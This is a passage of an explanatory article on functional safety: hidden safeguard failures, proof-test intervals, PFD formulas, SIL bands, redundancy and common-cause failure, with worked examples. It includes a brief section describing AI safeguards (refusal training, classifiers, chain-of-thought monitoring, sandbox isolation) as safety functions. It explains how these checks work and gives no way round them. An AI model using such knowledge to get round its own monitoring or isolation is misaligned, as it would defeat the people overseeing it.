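# Hidden safeguard failures, proof-test intervals and the probability of failure on demand

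## Safety functions, demands and hidden failures

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, which must act correctly when something else has gone wrong. Examples include smoke alarms and valves that cut off fuel to an overheating furnace. Most such equipment is nearly always on standby, so its failures can go unnoticed. When a pump breaks down, someone notices that the flow has stopped, but a shut-off valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working one until it has to close. Engineers therefore estimate how likely a safeguard is to be broken when it is needed, and schedule tests to keep that likelihood low.

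A smoke alarm with a dead battery is a household example of a hidden failure. It is silent, as a working alarm normally is, so the fault shows only when somebody presses the test button or there is a fire. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, from the National Fire Protection Association, an American standards body, reports that battery-powered alarms operated in 81% of the fires large enough to trigger them, and mains-powered alarms in 94%. According to Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*, 43% of the alarms that failed in US data up to 2016 had missing or disconnected batteries, and another 25% had dead ones. Pressing the test button reveals either fault. The figures come mainly from fires reported to fire departments, so they probably omit small fires that a working alarm helped someone put out, and to that extent they understate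 how reliable the alarms are.

### Safety functions and demands

A safety function is the action a safeguard must take when a dangerous condition arises, such as closing a valve or sounding an alarm. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes actions that prevent a hazard from starting, detect its onset, end it, bring the plant to a safe state or limit the consequences. A whole chain of equipment carries out the function, and the HSE counts every element the function needs as part of the safety system, including electricity, compressed air and any operator who has to respond to an alarm. It assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Even when alarms, instructions and training have been designed with exceptional care, it does not accept a claimed probability of operator failure below one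 in a hundred.

A demand is an occasion, arising from the plant or its surroundings, on which the safety function has to act. Green's *Quantitative Assessments of System Reliability* (1972) describes a chemical plant that mixes a reactive feed in stages and depends on electrical power. A loss of power is a demand because it leads to abnormal conditions, and the safety function is to shut off the feed. The protective system has three pressure switches and four thermocouples, and it acts when any two pressure switches or any two thermocouples indicate abnormal conditions.

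An accident happens only if a demand arrives while the safeguard is out of action. Green therefore multiplied the probability of a demand by the fraction of time the protection is dead. In his example, the chance of losing power over the period of interest is 0.1. If the protection were dead for 1% of that period, the chance of an accident would be 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. An engineer can reduce this chance by making power failures rarer or by improving the protective system. The multiplication assumes that demands and protection failures are independent. If whatever causes the demand also tends to disable the protection, the true chance is higher than this product.

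### Safe, dangerous, detected and undetected failures

A protective device can fail by acting when there is no hazard or by not acting when there is one. Mogan, Gray and Stewart (1975), in *Risk Analysis Applied to Flameproofing of Diesel Exhaust Systems*, drew this distinction for diesel machines in coal mines, where a backfire through the exhaust can ignite gas in the air. Two of the protective devices stop the engine when the water in an exhaust scrubber runs low or the exhaust gets too hot. Engineers now call an unnecessary stop a safe failure, and a failure to stop the engine during a hazard a dangerous failure. A safe failure still reduces output and can cause other problems, but at least everyone knows it has happened.

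Dangerous failures are divided further by whether anything reveals them. Green distinguished revealed faults, which the equipment's design or special monitoring exposes, from unrevealed faults, which stay hidden until a special test or a demand on the equipment. These categories are now called detected and undetected. A dangerous undetected failure disables the safety function without any immediate sign, and engineers write the rate of such failures as λ.

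Two kinds of test reduce the hidden part. A diagnostic test is an automatic check that runs far more often than any inspection and reveals some failures within seconds to hours. Many smoke alarms have a simple one that makes them chirp when the battery is low. An alarm with no battery cannot chirp, so whether a failure counts as detected depends on the available diagnostics as much as on the fault. A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal the failures that diagnostics miss, so that someone can repair them. The time between proof tests is τ. Few proof tests reveal everything, and test coverage is the share of dangerous undetected failures that a given test can reveal.

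The interval between inspections limits how long a fault can stay hidden. A fault that arises at a random moment stays hidden, on average, for half that interval. Mogan and colleagues therefore put the mean dead period at half a day for daily inspection, two and a half weeks for five-weekly maintenance, and a month and a half for a regulator's quarterly visit. Reliability depends critically on this interval when a system has few diagnostics, as the HSE notes of lower-integrity equipment.

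A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables several redundant safeguards at once. Mogan and colleagues considered a driver in a remote part of the mine whose scrubber has run dry and who disables both shutdown devices to keep the machine running until he can reach water. The two devices normally back each other up, but because his action disables both, the calculation has to treat them as one. The share of the failure rate due to common causes is written β.

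A systematic failure follows deterministically from an error in design, software, configuration or procedure. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, classes all software failures as systematic because a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a commentary on the standard's definitions, argues that statistics can still be applied to software, because the inputs to a deterministic program can arrive at random, which makes its failures occur at random too.

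### Two measures of reliability

The standard measure for a safeguard that rarely has to act is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average probability over time that the safety function cannot act if a demand arrives. IEC 61508 writes it as PFDavg and defines it as mean unavailability, which equals the long-run share of time for which the safeguard cannot act. If the safeguard is tested periodically, the probability at any given moment is lowest just after a test and rises until the next one. The graph of this probability is a sawtooth, and PFDavg is its average height.

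A safeguard may also be running and still give the wrong response. The chance of this on a given demand is its per-demand failure probability, which is a different quantity from PFDavg. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* gives the example of software that restarts between demands. Such a program is always available when a demand comes, so its PFDavg is zero, but it can still give a wrong answer. The standard itself separates the two quantities less clearly. A note to its 2010 definition of PFD includes failures caused by the demand itself, and according to another note, tests cannot detect these failures. But the two quantities call for different remedies. More frequent testing and repair reduce the time a valve stays broken, but they do not help when a program works as designed and the design is wrong.

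IEC 61508 has a second measure, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, for functions that act often or all the time. An interlock that stops a machine whenever a worker opens the guard may have to act dozens of times in a shift. If it fails, the next demand comes within minutes, so the rate of dangerous failures is close to the rate of dangerous events.

The 2010 edition of the standard moved the boundary between the two measures. In the first edition, a function was in "low demand" mode if demands came no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as proof tests. The 2010 edition kept only the once-a-year limit. The first edition also compared demands with tests because, when demands come much more often than tests, a demand usually reveals the fault, and an average over the test interval no longer describes the risk well.

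Each measure has four bands, the safety integrity levels or SILs, each a factor of ten wide.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | The same in words | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
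| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year. A function with a PFD of 0.1 and one demand a year fails when needed about once in ten years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is almost exactly the upper limit of SIL 1, the lowest level, in the last column. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one failure in about 114,000 years, which is far longer than the operating record of nearly any system, so no one can have measured it by counting failures. No one may claim better than the lower limit of SIL 4, which is one failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours. (The HSE's guidance puts the low-demand limit at one in a million, which conflicts with the standard's table and is probably a mistake.)

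In the American figures, battery-powered smoke alarms failed in 19% of the fires that should have set them off, which is too often even for SIL 1. Mains-wired alarms failed in 6%, which is within the SIL 1 band, but that alone would not qualify them for the rating because the standard also has requirements for design, management and redundancy. A SIL applies to a complete safety function, and the HSE warns that the level of the whole function must still be confirmed when a level is quoted for a single component.

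### From fractional dead time to IEC 61508

These ideas developed in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s, first in the nuclear industry and then in the chemical industry. Green was general manager of the Systems Reliability Service at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body for nuclear research. He called the fraction of time in which a safeguard cannot act its fractional dead time, which for a tested safeguard is the same as the PFD. His paper also tabulates failure rates from nuclear installations on land, including 0.14 faults a year for a pressure switch and 1.9 for a pneumatic shut-off valve. He reported that such rates could be used in other industries after allowing for different conditions.

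It is not certain who coined "fractional dead time", or when. Green was using it by February 1971, when the publisher received his manuscript. He cited a 1967 article in the journal *Control* by A. J. Bourne, his frequent co-author, for the formula that covers periodically tested systems, so the calculation is at least that old.

Chemical companies adopted the method to deal with particular plants. Lees (1982), in *Quantitative Assessment and Reliability Engineering of Major Hazard Plants*, recalled that British firms decided to fit the processes they recognised as especially hazardous with trip systems, instruments that shut a process down when it leaves its safe limits. They designed these systems using fault trees, diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a large one. When they put numbers on the trees to estimate how often an accident would happen, they found that they needed a criterion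 to compare the estimate with. Lees's example is the ethylene oxide plant of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a leading British chemical company. *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk*, a paper from ICI's Mond Division, similarly describes how the division first judged hazards case by case, then concluded that it could not treat them consistently without an absolute scale.

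Trevor Kletz, the first safety adviser of ICI's Heavy Organic Chemicals Division, did much to spread this way of working. *Trevor Kletz* (2014), a profile in the British safety magazine SHP, describes him working closely with colleagues from the nuclear industry. With H. G. Lawley he compared trip systems with pressure relief valves, the mechanical valves that open when pressure gets too high. Lees cites this as a model of the "equivalent safety" argument, in which an engineer shows that a new arrangement carries no more risk than one that existing codes already permit. To make this argument, the engineer needs a figure for how often each device fails on demand, but doesn't need agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

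Common rules slowly replaced company rules. The HSE issued guidance on programmable electronic safety systems in 1987, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets worldwide standards for electrical equipment, published the first parts of IEC 61508 in 1998. The second edition followed on 30 April 2010. A companion standard, IEC 61511, applies the same scheme to refineries, chemical works and other process plants. The IEC's 2026 catalogue still lists the 2016 edition of its main part, with a 2017 amendment.

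A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to completion, but the 2010 edition remains current as of October 2026. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, reported the release of the first committee draft in October 2022 and expected parts of it to make "some people very unhappy" (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). The IEC registered the final text of Part 3, on software, for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and the vote on Part 1, on general requirements, is listed to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027. The changes include a clarification in the scope of Part 1 about artificial intelligence, as a class of software technology, and requirements in Part 3 for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works.

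### Safeguards on AI systems

An AI safeguard is anything meant to stop an AI system causing harm, and developers rely on four main kinds. Safety training happens during development. After a model's initial training on a large body of text, developers train it further to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions to make a nerve agent. The refusal is the safety function and the dangerous request is the demand. The model produces refusals with the same numerical weights as every other answer and has no separate part for refusing. Companies and their customers often change those weights by fine-tuning the finished model, which means training it further on new data, usually to adapt it to a task such as answering a bank's customers. Classifiers are separate programs, commonly smaller AI models, that score a user's request or the model's answer and block whatever scores above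 a set threshold.

In monitoring, people or programs watch a system while it works, and raise an alarm or halt it if its behaviour looks harmful. A monitor may also check the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, for signs of misbehaviour. Isolation restricts what the system can reach by running it in a closed environment, often called a sandbox, with no access to the internet or other computers, or with access only to those on an approved list. For isolation, the demand is an attempt to connect to something outside the permitted area, and the safety function is to block the connection.

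## Calculating the probability of failure on demand

The simplest form of the calculation uses two numbers, the rate of dangerous undetected failures (λ) and the time between proof tests (τ). For example, a function might close a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. It has one pressure sensor, one valve and one logic unit, the small computer that decides whether to act. Their combined rate of dangerous undetected failures is λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one in 57 years. A technician tests the whole function once a year, so τ is 8,760 hours. Lundteigen and Rausand use the same two figures for a single component in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU.

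### One channel

A channel is a set of equipment that can carry out the safety function by itself, and this function has only one. Engineers usually assume that λ is constant, which means that a working channel is as likely to fail in the next hour when it is ten years old as when it is new. In a short time Δt it fails with probability λΔt and survives with probability 1 − λΔt. To get through a longer time t it has to survive every short step in turn, so the survival probabilities multiply. As the steps get shorter, their product approaches e^(−λt). The probability that the channel has failed by time t after its last test is therefore:

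PFD(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Time restarts from zero at each test, assuming the test reveals every hidden failure and the repair leaves the equipment as good as new. If the test misses some faults, the formula needs an extra term.

When λt is small, 1 − e^(−λt) is almost equal to λt. In the example the probability climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to 0.0087 after six months and 0.0174 after a year. The test then brings it back to zero, which completes one tooth of the sawtooth. Averaging over the interval gives:

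PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) ≈ λτ/2

The last step treats each tooth as a triangle, whose average height is half its peak. For the example, λτ/2 is 0.00876 and the exact average is 0.00871, both of which put the function in SIL 2.

The approximation always overestimates the probability, by a fraction of roughly λτ/3. Sources differ on when this is acceptable. *Les probabilités de défaillance comme indicateurs de performance des barrières techniques* (Brissaud and Lanternier, 2009) asks for λτ to be far below 0.01, while *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) accepts anything below 0.1. In the example, λτ is 0.0175, which is above the stricter limit, but the error is only 0.6%. Even at 0.1, the error is only about 3%. Green and Bell apply the formula to a function with a slightly lower failure rate (1.6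 × 10⁻⁶ per hour) that is tested only every ten years, and get 0.070, where the exact formula gives 0.067.

PFDavg is proportional to τ, so testing twice as often halves it without any new equipment. Green and Bell's function has a PFDavg of 0.007 (SIL 2) with yearly tests and 0.014 (SIL 1) with a test every two years.

### Average and peak

Just before each test, the probability that the example function has failed is 0.0174, twice the average. The probability passes 0.01 about seven months after a test and stays in the SIL 1 band for the five months until the next one. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook for a method widely used in the Norwegian petroleum industry, point out that the average can meet a target even when the peak exceeds it. IEC 61508 sets its target for the average, so the function still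 qualifies as SIL 2 on this measure.

The average is the right figure if demands are equally likely at any time of year. But suppose the plant tests its valves every spring, and the pressure mostly rises in late winter, when pipes freeze. Most demands then come near the top of the sawtooth, where the chance of failure is close to 0.017. An engineer who knows that demands are seasonal can lower this chance at no cost by moving the test to just before the dangerous season.

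An average of 0.00876 corresponds to about 77 hours of dead time a year, but most years have none. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that about 56 yearly tests will pass before one finds a failure. When a test does find one, the function has been dead for about six months on average. A plant with only one such function may never see a failed test, and its owner can learn very little about λ from that function's record. With 25 such components on a site, Lundteigen and Rausand expect a test to find a failure about every second year.

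### Repair time and the parts of a function

λτ/2 covers only the time when nobody knows that the function is dead. After a test reveals the fault, the function stays dead until someone has repaired it. If the plant keeps running meanwhile, this adds λ times the mean repair time. A 24-hour repair adds 0.00005 in the example, about half a percent of the total. A repair that takes a month adds 0.0015, which raises the total to 0.0102 and takes the function out of SIL 2.

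Lundteigen and Rausand describe a safety valve in a subsea well that has a failure rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested every six months. Repairing it takes a month because the operator has to hire a rig. Undetected failures contribute 0.0175 to the valve's probability of failure on demand, and repairs add 0.0058, so a quarter of its downtime comes after someone has found the fault.

Switching the function off for a four-hour test each year adds 4/8,760, or about 0.0005, to the probability of failure on demand. This is nearly ten times the contribution of the 24-hour repair, because the test happens every year and the repair only about once in 57 years.

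Hauge and colleagues keep this known downtime separate from the hidden part. People who know that a safeguard is out of action can shut the plant down, in which case the downtime adds no risk, or put a temporary measure in its place, but they can do nothing about a fault they have not found. Failures that a diagnostic test reveals at once are also known, so each adds only its repair time, which is usually hours, compared with an average of six months for a hidden fault in the example.

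The 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is itself a sum. The function fails if the sensor, the logic unit or the valve fails, so when the probabilities are small the engineer adds them. Suppose the parts have these rates:

| Part | Failures per hour | PFDavg with yearly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0022 |
| Logic unit | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0004 |
| Valve | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0061 |
| Whole function | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0088 |

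With these rates, a logic unit that never failed would lower the total by only 5%, while a valve with half the failure rate would lower it by 35%. Three parts with a PFDavg of 0.004 each are individually within SIL 2, but their sum is 0.012, which is SIL 1. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the sum must also include anything else that can disable the function by itself, such as the loss of a power supply it depends on.

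### From PFD to accident rate

The engineer turns PFDavg into an accident rate by multiplying it by the demand rate D:

accident rate = D × PFDavg ≈ Dλτ/2

If the pressure in the example rises too high once in ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.00876 per year, or about once in 1,140 years. In *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, King works through a similar case with a less reliable function. Its dangerous failure rate is 0.04 per year and it is tested yearly, so its PFDavg is 0.02. With one demand in ten years, this gives one accident in 500 years.

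King then raises the demand rate to 100 a year. The product is now two accidents a year, although the function fails only once in 25 years. This cannot be right if a missed demand reveals the fault, because there can then never be more accidents than failures. The first demand after a failure causes an accident, someone finds the fault, and after the repair there are no more accidents until the function fails again.

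The correct rate follows from asking how likely a demand is to arrive before the next test. Suppose the function fails with a time s left until the test. If demands arrive at random at rate D, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−Ds). The failure can happen at any point in the interval, so s is equally likely to have any value between zero and τ. Averaging over s and multiplying by the failure rate gives:

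accident rate ≈ λ[1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ))/(Dτ)]

The average in square brackets has the same form as the one used for PFDavg, with D in place of λ. When Dτ is small, the average is close to Dτ/2 and the accident rate reduces to the simple product. When Dτ is large, the average approaches one and the accident rate approaches λ. King uses a slightly different curve, λ(1 − e^(−Dτ/2)), taken from a textbook by Trevor Kletz. This curve treats every failure as if it happened halfway through the interval.

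| Demands per test interval | Simple product | Average over the interval | Kletz's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05λ | 0.048λ | 0.049λ |
| 1 | 0.5λ | 0.37λ | 0.39λ |
| 10 | 5λ | 0.90λ | 0.99λ |
| 100 | 50λ | 0.99λ | 1.00λ |

At ten demands per interval, the example function would have an accident about once in 63 years, but the simple product predicts one every 11 years. The product is already about a third too high at one demand a year with yearly tests, which is the limit of low-demand mode in IEC 61508. Overestimating the accident rate is safe, but it can be expensive. King describes a drum that collects gas on an oil and gas installation, where the operators expected about 22 demands a year on the function that prevents overpressure. The other safeguards and conditions between a failure of this function and an explosion had a combined probability of 2 in 100,000, and the target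 was one explosion in a million years. Under the simple product, the function had to meet SIL 2. The calculation for frequent demands allowed 0.05 dangerous failures a year, which corresponds to SIL 1, and a SIL 1 function is cheaper to build and maintain.

Functions with frequent demands are uncommon in process plants. King collected figures from specialists for 273 functions in five groups, and eight of them had frequent demands.

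The lower figures all assume that someone notices the missed demand. If another safeguard stops the event each time and nobody asks why the first one did nothing, the function stays failed until its next test and misses every demand in between. The simple product then gives the correct rate of missed demands, even when it exceeds λ.

Frequent demands also change which failures matter. At low demand, a fault found by diagnostics hardly matters because it is nearly always repaired before the next demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, note that at high demand a detected failure can also cause an accident, unless the system automatically brings the plant to a safe state in time. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* proposes a way to treat both modes alike, using formulas in which each demand also serves as a test.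 It argues for using the resulting PFDavg or accident rate at both low and high demand, and the hourly failure rate only for functions that act continuously.

### Redundant channels

Designers install a second channel to get a much lower PFDavg. Suppose the vessel has two complete sets of sensor, logic unit and valve, either of which can shut off the feed, and a technician tests both on the same day. The function is unavailable only if both channels have failed. If they fail independently, the probability of this at time t is (1 − e^(−λt))², or about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval.

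Squaring the single-channel result would give (λτ)²/4, which is too low. The two channels are tested on the same date, so the probability that both have failed is highest just before the next test. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, warn against this mistake in fault trees. The engineer has to combine the probabilities at each moment and then take the average. When any one of three channels is enough, averaging first gives half the right answer.

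For the example (λτ)²/3 is 0.0001, which would be 86 times better than one channel. Real pairs don't achieve this because of common-cause failures, such as the same dirt blocking both valves. The usual model treats these as one extra component, with a failure rate of βλ, that can disable the whole function:

PFDavg ≈ (λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With β = 5%, the common-cause term is 0.00044, about four-fifths of the total of 0.00054. This total is in the SIL 3 range and is about one-sixteenth of the value for a single channel. A fuller version of the formula uses only the independent share of λ in the first term, which lowers the total by 2%. Adding more channels barely reduces the total, as the table shows for the same λ, τ and β.

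| Arrangement | Formula for independent failures | Independent failures only | With common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λτ/2 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Two channels, one is enough | (λτ)²/3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three channels, one is enough | (λτ)³/4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three channels, two must act | (λτ)² | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

In this model, adding identical channels cannot reduce PFDavg below β times the single-channel figure, so at β = 5% redundancy can reduce it by at most a factor of 20. The pair's PFDavg is also sensitive to β, which is hard to measure. If β is 10%, it is 0.00098, barely within SIL 3.

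Designers often choose the two-out-of-three arrangement in the last row for sensors because one faulty sensor cannot then shut the plant down by itself. The formula adds the contributions of the three possible pairs, since the function fails if any two of the three sensors have failed. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests and β = 10%, common-cause failures contribute 87% of PFDavg.

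Assuming that a common cause always disables every channel is a simplification. Hauge and colleagues correct β with a factor that depends on the number of channels and how many must act, and IEC 61508 has its own correction. Channels of different makes need another adjustment because the standard's formula assumes identical channels. Engineers usually enter the higher failure rate for both. In *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* (2016), Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck give each channel its own rate and apply β to the lower of the two, since common-cause failures cannot be more frequent than all the failures of the better channel. If the second channel in the example fails a quarter as often as the first, this reduces PFDavg from 0.00054 to about 0.00014, with β still at 5%.

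Repairs need more care with a pair of channels, because hidden failures contribute so little to the pair's probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand consider two channels with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests and a one-month repair, ignoring common-cause failures. Hidden failures contribute 0.000026. If the crew switches off both channels to repair one while the plant keeps running, repairs add 0.0015, more than fifty times as much. If the working channel stays in service, repairs add less than 0.00004.

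### How hidden faults accumulate

The next demand reveals a failure in a single-channel function. With two channels, the plant still shuts down if one has failed, because the other closes its valve. The fault therefore remains unless someone checks both channels after the demand. A second fault can then disable the other channel. After a year, the probability that at least one channel of the example pair has failed is 3.4%, twice the figure for a single channel, because there is twice as much equipment to fail.

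Missed tests therefore raise the PFDavg of redundant systems by a larger factor. If nobody tests the example for five years, the PFDavg of a single channel rises fivefold, from 0.0088 to 0.044. The independent part for the pair rises 25-fold, since it depends on the square of the interval, and the pair's total rises nearly ninefold to 0.0048. The pair's sawtooth also has a different shape, because the independent part stays low for the first months and then curves upwards to a peak of three times its average.

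A test that only checks whether the plant shuts down passes even when one channel has failed, so, like a demand, it doesn't reveal the failure. Green and Bell's test procedure requires the technician to test every voting arrangement in the function to check whether each channel can act without the others.

Staggered testing limits the accumulation in another way. The technician still tests each channel once a year but tests the second six months after the first, so the two channels never reach their highest probability of failure at the same time. Lundteigen and Rausand set up the integral for this case and leave the solution to software. For two identical channels with small λτ and tests half an interval apart, the average probability of failure on demand is 5(λτ)²/24 instead of (λτ)²/3, a reduction of 37.5%.

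The reduction for common-cause failures is larger in absolute terms. If something disables both channels, the next test of either one finds the failure in that channel, and repairing it restores the function. The wait for a test is now at most six months and three months on average, so the common-cause term falls by half. The example pair's probability of failure on demand falls from 0.00054 to about 0.00028 with the same number of tests.

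Demands can also reveal some hidden faults, as proof tests do. Hauge and colleagues explain that analysts don't normally count demands as tests because a real demand cannot be predicted and finding the fault at that moment is too late. This is true of a single channel, but if one channel of a pair has failed, the other still acts, and someone who examines both afterwards can repair the fault before the second channel fails.

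Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated such a pair over a wide range of demand rates. With long test intervals, the accident rate first rose as demands became more frequent. It then fell because demands exposed single faults early, and rose again when demands became so frequent that many arrived during repairs. In the middle range, the usual PFD formula was "exceedingly conservative", while the formula for dangerous failures per hour could give too low a figure. This underestimate matters because IEC 61508 prescribes the hourly measure as soon as demands exceed one a year. Demands expose faults early only if the plant's staff record each demand and check each channel after it.

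### Comparing the modelling methods

The formulas so far assume identical channels, constant failure rates and simultaneous tests that find every failure. When these assumptions don't hold, engineers can use longer formulas or build a model. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures disable the function, and software uses it to calculate the probability of failure at each moment and then averages the results over time. A Markov model lists every state the system can be in, such as "one channel working, one under repair", and the rates at which it moves between them. A simulation generates many possible histories of the system and measures the fraction of time the function is unavailable.

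Brissaud and Oliveira applied all of these to the same six cases, which combined three arrangements of channels with a favourable and an unfavourable set of data. The unfavourable set had five times the failure rate, weaker diagnostics, more common-cause failures, yearly instead of half-yearly proof tests, and tests that found 70% of hidden failures instead of 90%. The table shows PFDavg over eight years.

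| Case | Simulation | Markov model | Fault tree | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, favourable | 0.00741 | 0.00741 | 0.00743 | 0.00746 |
| One channel, unfavourable | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.138 |
| Two channels, one is enough, favourable | 0.000430 | 0.000429 | 0.000431 | 0.000431 |
| Two channels, one is enough, unfavourable | 0.0283 | 0.0283 | 0.0293 | 0.0325 |
| Three channels, two must act, favourable | 0.000547 | not modelled | 0.000548 | 0.000549 |
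| Three channels, two must act, unfavourable | 0.0543 | not modelled | 0.0559 | 0.0698 |

With favourable data the methods agree to within 1%. With unfavourable data the fault trees give results up to 3.5% too high, because they allow one channel to be in two failed states at once. The formula gives results up to 28.5% too high, because it requires the product of failure rate and time to stay below 0.1, and this product was 0.213 for the failures that the proof test cannot find. The differences between the methods do not change the SIL band in any of the six cases.

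The comparison used a long formula that DNV, the authors' employer, developed as an alternative to those in IEC 61508, so the good agreement doesn't necessarily extend to the standard's own formulas or to λτ/2. Applying λτ/2 to a test that misses 30% of hidden failures would underestimate the probability of failure on demand, making the safeguard seem more reliable than it is.

The methods differ more in the work they require. Brissaud and Oliveira decided not to build the Markov model for three channels, which would have needed 35 states. Their simulations took 40 to 75 minutes per case. They recommend fault trees for most systems and simulation for those in which the order of events matters, and see no real advantage in Markov models. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Tveit's 2015 master's thesis from the University of Oslo, cites an earlier conclusion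 that Markov methods are the most suitable, but uses simulation for complex systems. Gabriel and colleagues prefer formulas because an engineer can put them in a spreadsheet, whereas the larger models need a trained reliability specialist.

The input data have a much larger effect than the method. PFDavg for one channel is 17 times higher with the unfavourable data than with the favourable data. According to Hauge and colleagues, manufacturers often predict failure rates ten or more times lower than those plants have recorded in operation. For a single channel, an error of that size shifts the result by a whole safety integrity level.

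Part of the gap arises because manufacturers' figures often leave out failures caused by installation, operation or maintenance at the plant, such as a sensor that was isolated for maintenance and never reconnected. IEC 61508 requires a calculation only for random hardware failures, and deals with systematic ones through rules for design and management. Hauge and colleagues include in λ the systematic failures that a proof test can reveal, because they want the predicted figure to match what happens at the plant. Two engineers can therefore use the same formula for the same valve and get different levels, depending on which failures they counted.

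## Choosing the proof-test interval and checking it against records

Engineers also use λτ/2 in reverse. If they know the failure rate and the PFDavg a function has to achieve, they can solve for the longest interval that still achieves it:

τ = 2 × required PFDavg / λ

The required PFDavg depends on the accident rate the plant's owner will accept. In the pressure vessel example, the pressure rises too high once in ten years. If the owner accepts one accident in 2,000 years, the function may fail on at most one demand in 200, so the required PFDavg is 0.005. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, τ is 5,000 hours, or just under seven months.

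### From a required probability to a schedule

The parts of a function don't all need the same interval, so the engineer divides the required PFDavg among them and solves for each part's interval separately. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* applies λτ/2 to each component in this way, for functions with rare demands and repairs that are short compared with the interval. The table does the same for the vessel, using an illustrative division.

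| Part | Allotted PFDavg | Longest interval | Scheduled interval | Resulting PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.0015 | 6,000 hours | 6 months | 0.0011 |
| Logic unit | 0.0005 | 10,000 hours | 12 months | 0.0004 |
| Valve | 0.0030 | 4,286 hours | 6 months | 0.0031 |
| Whole function | 0.0050 | | | 0.0046 |

Six months is 4,380 hours, so the valve slightly exceeds its share. This doesn't matter, because the other two parts use less than theirs and the requirement applies to the total.

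The result depends on λ, which at this stage is only an estimate. Vatn (2006) starts from a cautious value, one that the true rate has a 70% chance of being below, and then chooses the longest interval that still meets the target. If the uncertainty in λ is about as large as λ itself, the cautious value is roughly 20% above the mean. The limit for the vessel function then falls from 5,000 hours to about 4,150, a little less than six months.

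The next step is to check that the plant can test that often. A full test of a shut-off valve usually interrupts production. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) note that companies therefore test in batches, often during a yearly planned shutdown, in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, written for the Norwegian offshore industry. The usual intervals are 3, 6, 12, 24 and sometimes 36 months. If the vessel's plant stops only once a year, its single-channel function has a PFDavg of 0.0088 and misses the target. The owner can then pay for an extra stop, buy a more reliable valve or install a second channel. With yearly tests, a second channel would lower the PFDavg to about 0.0005.

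IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, bases the proof-test interval on the PFDavg calculation. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* (2019), an article by a safety consultancy, quotes the clause from both editions. The 2003 edition said only that this calculation decides the frequency. Under the 2016 edition, the schedule must also follow the safety requirements specification, which sets out what each function has to do and how reliably. The calculation must be for the system "as installed in the operating environment", so the failure rate used for a valve that handles sandy oil must reflect the sand.

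Manufacturers' manuals often recommend an interval too, typically at least one test a year. If the calculation allows two years and the manual recommends one, Risknowlogy advises following the manual, because the calculation is uncertain and the manufacturer knows the product best. Any legal requirement comes before both, and the more frequent test always takes precedence. The article's author, an expert witness in several court cases about IEC 61508, had never seen a court decide this question.

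### The failure-finding interval

Aircraft maintenance has its own version of this calculation. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense, Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines sorted maintenance tasks by the kind of failure they address. For a hidden function, whose failure the crew would not notice in normal operation, they prescribed a "failure-finding" task, which is a scheduled check of whether the item still works. John Moubray later adapted the method for other industries, and his textbook *Reliability-centred Maintenance* gives the interval as:

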